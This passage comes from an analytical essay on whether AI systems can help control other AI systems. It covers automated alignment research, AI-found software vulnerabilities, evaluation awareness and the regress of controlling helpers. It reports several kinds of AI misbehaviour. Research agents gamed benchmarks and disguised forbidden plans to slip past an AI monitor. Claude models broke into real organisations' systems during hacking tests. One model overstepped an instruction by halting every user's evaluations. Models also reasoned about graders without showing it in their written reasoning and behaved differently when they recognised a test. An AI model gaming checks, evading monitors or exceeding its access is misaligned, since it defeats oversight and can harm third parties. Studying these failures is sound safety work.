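Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the training had closed:

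c = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model was honest in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, c is 0.5. They then combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean:

overall score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

The ordinary average of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 is 0.6, but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent couldn't get a good score by doing very well on two benchmarks and ignoring the third. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

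For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original ones.

Another check used Petri, an open-source tool from 2025 that audits a model's behaviour automatically. It puts the model in simulated situations that might lead it to misbehave, in conversations that can last several turns. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. Petri is also an example of AI helping with control, because it looks for misbehaviour without a person having to write and read every conversation. But a model may behave differently in real use, and Chen and colleagues describe all their tests as proxies.

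The agents reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. In some runs on sycophancy, for example, the full team of agents closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

Fixing one failure can also make another worse. For example, training a model to behave consistently can strengthen its existing bad tendencies. Chen and colleagues therefore had agents work for a week on all ten failures together, in two models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the agents reduced all ten. This encouraging result suggests that at least some repairs don't make other failures worse.

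### How the agents compared with researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours to develop one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

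But only the agents could test and revise their ideas, and they had two days to do it. They also produced roughly 150 scored methods for each failure, compared with about four ideas from people. If the human and agent ideas were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, an agent would still get the top score for a given failure about 97% of the time, and agents would get the top score for all seven failures more than 80% of the time.

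So the comparison doesn't show that the agents had better ideas, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. They think it supports a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Searching through 150 methods is still very useful, even if the average method is unremarkable.

Choosing the best of 150 scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If random variation typically moves a score by 2 points, the best of 150 useless methods will seem to gain about 5 points. The hidden benchmarks help correct for this, since the agents never saw how their methods scored on them.

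The methods were also less varied than their number suggests. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on better versions of its own answers, and 95% of those for reducing power-seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This lack of variety did little harm when tests could reject a bad method. Without good tests, a weakness in the most common method would affect nearly all of the agents' work.

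Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Sometimes it made training data that imitated a benchmark, or tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI monitor. Chen and colleagues excluded all these attempts, only one of which had ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. However, they relied on Claude Opus 4.8 to do the research, approve the code and confirm suspected cheating, so they may have missed cheating that every copy of the model overlooks. They add that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

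### Helping to train a more capable model

Drexler's claim depends on whether AI can help with the most capable systems, not just the small models that are convenient for experiments. In an early test of this, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and had Sonnet 5 create training data to reduce all ten failures.

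In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets. The best one brought the model's score in Petri audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. It contained about 2,400 examples, whereas published methods for training other models have used hundreds of thousands.

This is an impressive result for less than three days' work, but it probably overstates how much of the job the agent could do. The unfinished model had already received some safety training. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing the Petri score directly, so the 65% comes from the same kind of audit it had optimized for. A company also has to guard against many more failures than these ten.

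Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach could fail in several ways. Agents can't train away a failure that nobody has a test for, such as one that is very rare or appears only in a more capable model. They suggest training a model to forecast such failures from the record of earlier generations. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Each experiment would then take much longer than 30 minutes, so safety could improve more slowly than capabilities. A research agent that pursued a high score more strongly might also tamper with the tests.

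### Learning from a weaker teacher

A few months before, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had given agents a problem that is closer to the control of superintelligence. People may have to train systems that are more capable than they are, and some of their feedback will be wrong. To study this, researchers let a weak model label the training examples for a stronger one. They want the strong model to make good use of the labels without copying the weak model's mistakes. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

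PGR = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, the strong model reaches about 65% at a PGR of 0.23 and about 79% at a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and got a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

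The agents had worked on judging which of two chat responses people prefer. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, still twice the human result. Their second-best method did well on mathematics but worsened the results on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system, the improvement was only half a point and could have been due to chance. They suspect their quick trial didn't test the method fairly. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents had worked with.

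The agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks, and when they changed the set-up to prevent some of them, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing tests that measure the right thing will replace having ideas and trying them out as the difficult part of this research. If so, AI help eases the shortage of human effort for ideas and experiments but makes the shortage of effort for designing tests more important.

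People also contributed more than one would infer from the final score. Wen and colleagues found that the agents progressed much faster when each had a different starting direction, even a vague one. Otherwise, they quickly settled on similar ideas. Chen and colleagues, however, found no benefit from starting their agents with human ideas, perhaps because those agents had already read a survey of the field.

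### Research without a score

The agents in both projects had a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions with no such number. The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

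The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made little progress on the questions. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

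The agents also made poor use of criticism. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers never recommended accepting their drafts and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. In Drexler's terms, the AI critics did their job fairly well, but the system that had to act on their criticism did so poorly.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all of the same weaknesses when they repeated the test on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software to run the agent, though more capable models may do better.

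Opus 4.8 was also the main model in the successful work by Chen and colleagues, so a lack of general ability can't fully explain its failure here. In that work, the agents could see from a clear score when a method had failed and when to try something else. Here they had to judge this for themselves, and did so badly. Safety research is full of fuzzy judgements that even experts get wrong. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a task that seems well defined, such as searching a model for flaws, requires decisions about which behaviour to look for and how to interpret it.

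### Finding and repairing flaws in software

AI systems have found far more problems in ordinary software than in other AI systems, and public records show what happened to many of those problems. Although a flaw in a web browser isn't itself an AI-control problem, misbehaving AI agents can use such flaws to reach systems that people want to keep them out of. Repairing software therefore leaves these agents fewer ways to do harm. Drexler's proposed security services would help in the same way.

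In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model. They were to use it to find flaws in important software that attackers could exploit.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had some of the best results. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. AI found 271 of the 423. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), open-source projects had mostly regarded AI-written security reports as "unwanted slop" only a few months earlier.

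Mozilla repaired the Firefox bugs that Anthropic's AI system Mythos found, but the number of bugs depends on how they are counted, as it does for control problems. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* points out that the official security notice for the patched version has only 41 entries, because one entry can cover several bugs.

Mozilla had also used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search Firefox two versions earlier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says Mythos Preview found over ten times as many vulnerabilities. A program in which one generation of AI finds few flaws may therefore still contain hundreds that the next can find.

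Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes figures showing that, as of 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to maintainers and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The proportion with known patches had doubled, from about 6% to 12%, but the number without one had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

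Many more findings had not reached the maintainers. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94% of these as real, but that figure includes bugs already reported and bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without this review.

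Outside analysts are less impressed. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same findings (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high.

In November, Garrity found only 217 fixed vulnerabilities in Anthropic's public list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the list's 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Delays in updating the list may explain some of the gap between 217 and the other count, 629, but the full reason isn't clear. Even if 629 is right, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic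 reported.

Repair is slow mainly because every report needs an expert's attention, including the wrong ones. OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Only about one report in ten over the past year led to a published vulnerability. If each report took an engineer one day, that increase would raise the monthly work from less than half of one engineer's time to more than three engineers' full time.

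The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 vulnerability reports through Glasswing. By early November he had examined 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Earlier in the year, curl's developers had stopped paying rewards for such reports because they received so many poor and sometimes fake ones. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google stopped accepting submissions to its own open-source rewards programme in October, after a large increase in invalid reports.

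AI can help to sort the reports as well as produce them. In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Companies that own their code can repair it faster. Anthropic said in May that its customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The delay in open-source software therefore seems to depend at least as much on who has the time and authority to make repairs as on how hard the repairs are.

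### One skill for defence and attack

A programmer repairing a vulnerability and an attacker exploiting it both need to know where the program does something its designers didn't intend and what triggers it. An AI system that can work this out from the code is useful to both, and its developer can't easily remove one use and keep the other.

Defenders have to repair the vulnerabilities an AI system finds and get users to install the repairs, while an attacker needs only one that is still open. Suppose a program has 50 vulnerabilities and an AI system can find 40 of them. If the maintainers repair all 40 and users install the new version, an attacker with the same system will find nothing to exploit. But if the maintainers have repaired only five, about the proportion in Anthropic's November figures, the attacker can choose from the remaining 35. The attacker might also get a better system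 that can find the ten that the first one missed.

Defenders can use an AI system first, as Glasswing's partners did, but this helps only if they finish the repairs before attackers have a similar one. Anthropic warned in May that finding vulnerabilities quickly but patching them slowly brings new risks. It also expected other companies to have equally capable models soon. An IBM executive quoted by TechRadar said that the time attackers need to exploit a vulnerability had fallen from days to as little as 29 minutes.

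Defenders' claims are also harder to check because publishing the details could help attackers. Software companies usually wait 90 days before publishing a vulnerability, or about 45 days after a patch is available, and Anthropic does the same. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company was asking people to trust it while releasing few details, and that almost nothing had been patched. Keeping any one unpatched vulnerability secret is reasonable, but the secrecy has left outsiders relying heavily on Anthropic's own totals.

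Some repairs don't require finding the vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily. Closing off such code protects against every flaw in it. After one report of such code, the maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, made about 20% of its code unreachable for people who haven't logged in. Drexler hoped for a similar benefit from compressing AI systems.

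### Found, repaired and still repaired

The balance between problems solved and problems created depends a good deal on whether findings lead to lasting repairs. A finding prevents no harm until somebody acts on it, and repairing one AI model helps much less if the failure returns in its successor.

| Work | Problems found | Problems repaired | Shown to stay repaired in a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
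| Chen and colleagues, open models | None new, since they chose ten known failures | All ten reduced | No, though the methods worked again on larger models |
| Chen and colleagues, early Claude Opus 4.8 | None new | Petri score of 65%, against 72% for the released model | Not tested |
| Wen and colleagues | Unexpected ways for agents to game a score | Most of the performance gap, on small models | No clear gain when they tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 |
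| Kirgis and colleagues | Many weaknesses in the agents' own papers | Few | Not applicable |
| Firefox, April 2026 | 271 vulnerabilities | 271 | Not shown |
| Anthropic's open-source reports, to November 2026 | 37,966 possible, 6,009 confirmed | 629 by Anthropic's count, 217 in its public list | Not shown |

The last column contains no clear success. Chen and colleagues repeated the repair on a larger model, which is useful but doesn't show that the repair lasts. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, a limitation that Anthropic repeats in its summary. This matters because developers often train a model on many other tasks before releasing it.

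Programmers usually build a new version of software from the existing code, so a fix carries over unless somebody undoes it. But when developers train a new AI model from scratch, they have to make the fix again and check that it still works on a model with different abilities.

Even in software, a repair may not reach everyone who needs it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses projects that have fixed a vulnerability in their main code but not in a released version. Anthropic's total of 629 counts patches that maintainers have released, but doesn't show how many users have installed them.

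For AI models, the trial with Claude Sonnet 5 comes closest to the evidence required for Drexler's claim, because one model reduced known failures in a slightly more capable one. Chen and colleagues did not check whether those ten failures appeared in the model that came after Claude Opus 4.8.

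## How each more capable system adds control problems

Training away known failures does little to prevent new ones in the next model. Critics of Drexler's claim expect new failures to keep appearing because people want help from the most capable AI systems, which are the hardest to control.

These critics describe a cycle. Developers build a more capable model, and because it works well, people give it harder jobs, more access and less supervision. It can then fail in ways its predecessor couldn't, and tests designed for the old model reveal less about the new one. People turn to AI for help with the new problems, and the AI best able to help is usually the new model. In the earlier illustration, each solution brings r new problems, and the critics expect r to rise from one generation to the next until it passes 1.

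Even if every step of this cycle happens, Drexler could still be right, because a new model might remove more expected harm than it adds. That depends largely on where the new problems come from. Some follow directly from greater ability, while others come from how people test, use and combine the systems, and people can change those practices.

### New abilities and new failures

A model that doesn't know how to break into a company's computers won't do it by mistake. By 2026 the leading models did know how. In outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview, as Anthropic reported in April, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. No other leading model had managed this. (It failed in a simulation of the computers that run industrial equipment.)

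Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models also gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability, although the testers had meant them to attack only fictional targets. Anthropic searched for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500.

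In a fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another outside system. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's first review missed a batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no more such cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### Was it the model or the set-up?

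In all four cases, someone had made a mistake. As Anthropic explained in September, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected it to the open internet.

At first Anthropic mostly blamed this mistake. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes the company's view in July that the incidents had more to do with how it had set up and run the tests than with the models' alignment. If that explanation were complete, it would support Drexler's position, because engineers can check a network connection without understanding a model's internals.

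Anthropic's September assessment contradicted this explanation, according to noze. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company also walked back a letter to Congress that had blamed misconfiguration. Paganini (2026) had already reported in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the three models in the July disclosure behaved differently once there was evidence that their targets were real. This suggests that the models' own tendencies mattered as well as the connection.

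Not all the incidents involved an accidental internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test, reported by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 4 August, in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. Like the models in the July incidents, it was running without the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's released models, which is normal in such tests. The incident is therefore much better evidence of what the model may do without those safeguards than of what customers should expect.

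Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers other cases, some from the company's everyday use of Claude. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, obtained data that required permission or a fee, and ran commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and reports minimal real-world impact.

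The break-ins required both a faulty set-up and a capable model. A model from a few years earlier, with the same accidental connection, would probably have found nothing it could break into. Suppose one test in 1,000 has an accidental connection, and a model breaks into a real system in 2% of those tests, or one in 50,000 tests overall. If the next model does so in 20% of them, engineers have to reduce accidental connections to one test in 10,000 to keep the rate of break-ins the same. Ordinary engineering can do this, but it has to keep improving as the models do, and mistakes that used to be harmless become worth fixing.

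Developers can also change the models through further training. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that this can reduce the behaviour behind the break-ins, although Anthropic doesn't know exactly what causes the behaviour. Training seems to have helped with Mythos Preview too. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in its own use of that model, and nearly all, including all the most severe, involved early versions.

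Training can't easily remove a model's ability to find software flaws, since defenders need the same skill as attackers. Even an obedient model may reveal a flaw. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines a model that is forbidden to attack software and is writing a secure chat program. It notices a previously unknown flaw in a standard encryption library and works around it. The model has obeyed its instructions, but anyone who reads the program may be able to tell where the flaw is.

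People also tend to address new kinds of safety failure only after models show them. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) writes that leading models have shown several such failures in the last two years, and he isn't sure that researchers clearly anticipated them. So far, people have been able to correct the models afterwards.

### When tests reveal less

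A test is a poor guide to real use if the model can detect that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of situations but never when it recognises a test. Then

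measured rate = 1% × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.98%. If it recognises 20.6%, they measure 0.79% and may believe they have reduced misbehaviour by about a fifth, although the true rate is still 1%. If it recognised 99% of tests, they would measure 0.01%.

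Current models seem to be a long way from 99%. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and, in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, found signs that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. Anthropic thought this rate was low enough, together with its other evidence, for it to understand the model reasonably well. It had not used the method on earlier models, so the figure can't show a trend.

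Later models have not shown a steady rise in evaluation awareness either. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, that model mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos did, although results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, describes its evaluation awareness as elevated but lower than in some other recent models.

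The average may also hide the cases that matter most. Real users rarely give a model a chance to take over a company's computers, so a test that does is probably easier to recognise than a test of ordinary politeness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as a limitation of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The obvious way to make tests harder for models to recognise is to make them more realistic. For Opus 5, Anthropic used its own code and sessions drawn from real work, choosing ones that would have given a model a good opportunity to undermine the company. With more realistic tests, testers need to be more careful about keeping the model away from real systems. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In the July incidents, their instructions described a simulation, but the targets were real. A model that behaves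 less carefully when it thinks nothing is at stake could do real damage in such a situation.

Developers also learn about a model from its written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's written reasoning was generally readable and a good guide to what the model would do. However, in a small number of training episodes, the model's internal activity showed signs of reasoning about how a grader would score its work, and none of this appeared in the text. The model could also do substantially more reasoning than its predecessor without writing anything down. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that written reasoning was becoming a poorer guide to the behavior of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

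Greater ability seems to be a direct cause of missing written reasoning, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps has less need to do so. The best reply to this concern is that researchers noticed the missing reasoning by looking inside the model. Drexler had proposed a similar approach, training one network to extract information from another. When Anthropic's researchers analysed examples of unwanted behaviour, they regularly found internal signs of rule-breaking or concealment, even where the written reasoning gave no clear indication. But they seem to have studied episodes they already knew about, which is easier than finding unknown ones among millions of ordinary transcripts.

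Training can improve a model's test results without fixing the underlying problem. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks Anthropic could call Mythos Preview its best-aligned model only because the company had superficially trained away a warning sign, strategic thinking towards unwanted actions. A model that doesn't think this way and one that hides it better would both score higher, so the scores can't show whether he is right. Evidence from inside the model might, if researchers don't also train the model against it.

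Some tests stop being useful once models pass them. Anthropic used to give its models a set of AI research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up AI development very much. Opus 5 beat the highest human threshold on all but two of the tasks, so the set no longer provides this reassurance. The company now relies mainly on its experience of using the model, including the judgement that Opus 5 is not close to replacing its researchers. This evidence is less precise than the test results were. Harder tests could restore some of the precision, and AI could help to write them, but developers need new ones for each generation of models.

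### More access and longer jobs

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it could measure. But it thought the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs in more remote places.

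A more capable model can do more harm when it does something nobody wanted. It also tends to use methods that an ordinary user wouldn't think of, so its work is harder to follow. And because it usually does well, people let it work unsupervised for longer and give it more access. In one incident, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop a single evaluation that was no longer useful. It stopped all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Taking an instruction too far is an old, common fault, but it did damage here because the model had access to everyone's work.

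Even a much more reliable model can cause more failures if people use it more. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and people give it a million tasks a year. It makes 100 serious mistakes. Its successor makes them in only 1 of every 50,000 tasks, but people give it twenty times as many tasks:

20,000,000 / 50,000 = 400

Although the successor is five times as reliable, it makes four times as many serious mistakes. If one serious mistake in 1,000 is irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible mistake in a year rises from about 10% to about 33%. Großmann similarly argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough for a system that people use millions of times.

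Real failure rates are of a similar size. In Anthropic's own use of Opus 5, monitoring caught the model trying to get around restrictions, or in rarer cases to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. This is fewer than 1 in 10,000, but 100 million responses could still contain several thousand such attempts. The rate was comparable to that of Mythos 5, so between these two models there was no clear improvement to offset any growth in use. (These attempts were all aimed at completing a user's task, and most would do little harm.)

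The comparison is unfair to the successor if people would have given the older model the same 20 million tasks, on which it would have made 2,000 serious mistakes. But they gave the successor twenty times as much work largely because it was better, and much of that work might otherwise have been done by people or not at all.

People decide how much access to give an AI system, but for Mythos Preview, Anthropic based that decision on tests that were weakest for the kind of work that required the most access. Anthropic kept the model out of its internal coding tools for the first 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen kinds of test. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic later admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first put them to use. Its automated tests had difficulty imitating long sessions on computers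 with network access, which is where the problems occurred.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed a significant safety risk with this model, but it considered the same standard of rigour insufficient for more capable ones. In July, it judged Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on an automated audit and left the risk rating unchanged.

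In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It kept that rating three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

These ratings support the view that a model can be both better aligned and riskier, and they come from a company with a commercial interest in finding its models safe. But they are verbal judgements without numbers, and they support the objection in different ways. In April, Anthropic thought the risk had increased because the model was more capable and people were using it more autonomously. In September, after the disclosures about the hacking tests, it attributed the increase to greater uncertainty. The September increase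 is therefore better evidence about how well the company understood its models than about how much more dangerous they had become.

### Groups of systems

People often run many AI systems together, and a group can fail even if each member passes its own tests, partly because the systems can interact in so many ways. A group of n systems contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten systems form 45 pairs. The roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages before the attack on Hugging Face formed about 719,000 pairs. Nobody can test that many pairs separately, and some failures involve more than two systems.

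Großmann discusses several recent experiments on groups of AI agents. In one, researchers built teams of agents from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The teams achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. In another, changing the order in which agents interacted could substantially change the group's decision, even when the models and instructions stayed the same. Großmann concludes that alignment doesn't carry over from individual agents to the group, so people have to establish it again for each group. He acknowledges that none of the studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The groups may therefore have magnified small faults in their members instead of creating new ones.

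This source of problems depends less on capability than the others do. One of Großmann's examples is a simple program that predicts crime. Police go where the program sends them and observe more crime there, and the program uses these observations to send even more police to the same place. More capable models add to these problems mainly because people can give them long jobs that many agents share.

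Better models may therefore do little to prevent group failures, but limiting the connections between systems might help. Drexler wanted AI components to have few, carefully chosen links, and engineers can restrict links without first making each system safer. This also takes continuing effort, since OpenAI tried to keep its agents apart and failed. Single systems can fail too. According to The National CIO Review, each of Anthropic's four break-ins involved one copy of Claude working on its assigned exercise, without coordinating or trying to hide what it had done.

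### Controlling the helper

People also have to control any AI system that tests, monitors or repairs other systems. If they use a second AI system to do this, they have to control that one too, which seems to lead to an endless regress. Many critics regard this as the decisive objection to relying on AI for control.

The regress ends if each helper is easier to control than the system it helps with. Suppose, on an invented scale, that people can control systems of difficulty up to 10 on their own and want to control one of difficulty 100. If each helper is half as difficult to control as the system it helps with, the helpers have difficulties of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. People can control the last one on their own, so four helpers are enough. If each helper is only 10% easier to control, people need 22. If each helper is just as hard to control as the system it helps with, no number of helpers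 is enough.

Longer chains are also less reliable. If each helper does its job 99% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of four works about 96% of the time and a chain of 22 about 80%. So it isn't enough for each helper to be slightly easier to control.

A helper can be easier to control because it is less capable, has a narrower job, or produces results that people can check. A program that checks mathematical proofs is an extreme case, since it is simple enough for people to inspect. The trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 helped to train an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 shows that a model can do useful work on a slightly more capable one. Even a very capable model is easier to control when it reads code on an isolated computer than when it works for days with internet access. Drexler's bounded services rely on this difference, which is probably the best answer to the regress.

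The AI systems that are easiest to control are often the least useful. People who want the best available help will choose the most capable model and give it the access it needs to work quickly. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without frequent human involvement. The model it considered its riskiest was therefore helping to build and protect other models. A model in this position could deliberately undermine the safety work it was given, and Anthropic includes this among the main risks it assesses.

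Using one model for everything replaces the regress with circular reasoning, because people then rely on the model's work to decide whether they can rely on the model. They can avoid this by using evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as proofs, experiments that people repeat themselves, or reviews by outsiders. METR began an independent investigation of the break-ins in September, and Anthropic gave it wide access to transcripts and staff. According to thezvi, METR also questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

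Conitzer thinks that fully automating alignment research is a contradiction in terms, because people would first have to build the AI system that does the research and make sure it is aligned, which is itself alignment research. This would be the last alignment research that people did, and he doubts they could do it well without a clear idea of what later systems might be like. On his account, full automation ends the regress at a single helper that people have to get right without being able to correct it later.

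He is more favourable to some help from AI while people stay involved. People could then correct a faulty helper, and each helper would need to be trustworthy only for its own job. But he doubts that people would really exercise control. He gives the example of a judge deciding whether to grant bail to a defendant whom an AI system has labelled high-risk. If experienced judges already tend to defer to fairly simple systems about familiar decisions, people would find it much harder to disagree with a superhuman system that vouched for an even more capable one.

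## Whether the help arrives before it is needed

Drexler expected people to have strong AI services before anyone built a dangerous agent. If he was wrong about the order, people could lose control of an agent before they had services good enough to help control it.

### Services and agents since 2019

Richard Ngo, an AI-safety researcher, published one of the earliest detailed criticisms, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several months of talking to Drexler about the idea. He still accepted some of Drexler's order. He found it plausible that services would replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly all of those jobs better than people. For instance, software might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers without understanding the law as lawyers do.

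Ngo's doubts were mostly about what happens after that. He thought a very powerful service would be hard to make safe on its own, and that weak services would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a single agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding while another did the writing. Different services would also need many of the same abilities, so he thought it would be more efficient to put those abilities in one system, especially if it could pick up new tasks without retraining.

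He also expected companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategy or another's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep them. It may then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

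Much of what companies had built by 2026 looks like what Ngo expected, with one general model doing many different jobs and running as an agent for days at a time. Drexler argued in 2023 that language models still fitted his picture, because people used them for bounded tasks. He expected the services that deal with people and coordinate other models to work much like well-behaved general agents, but be easier to monitor and correct.

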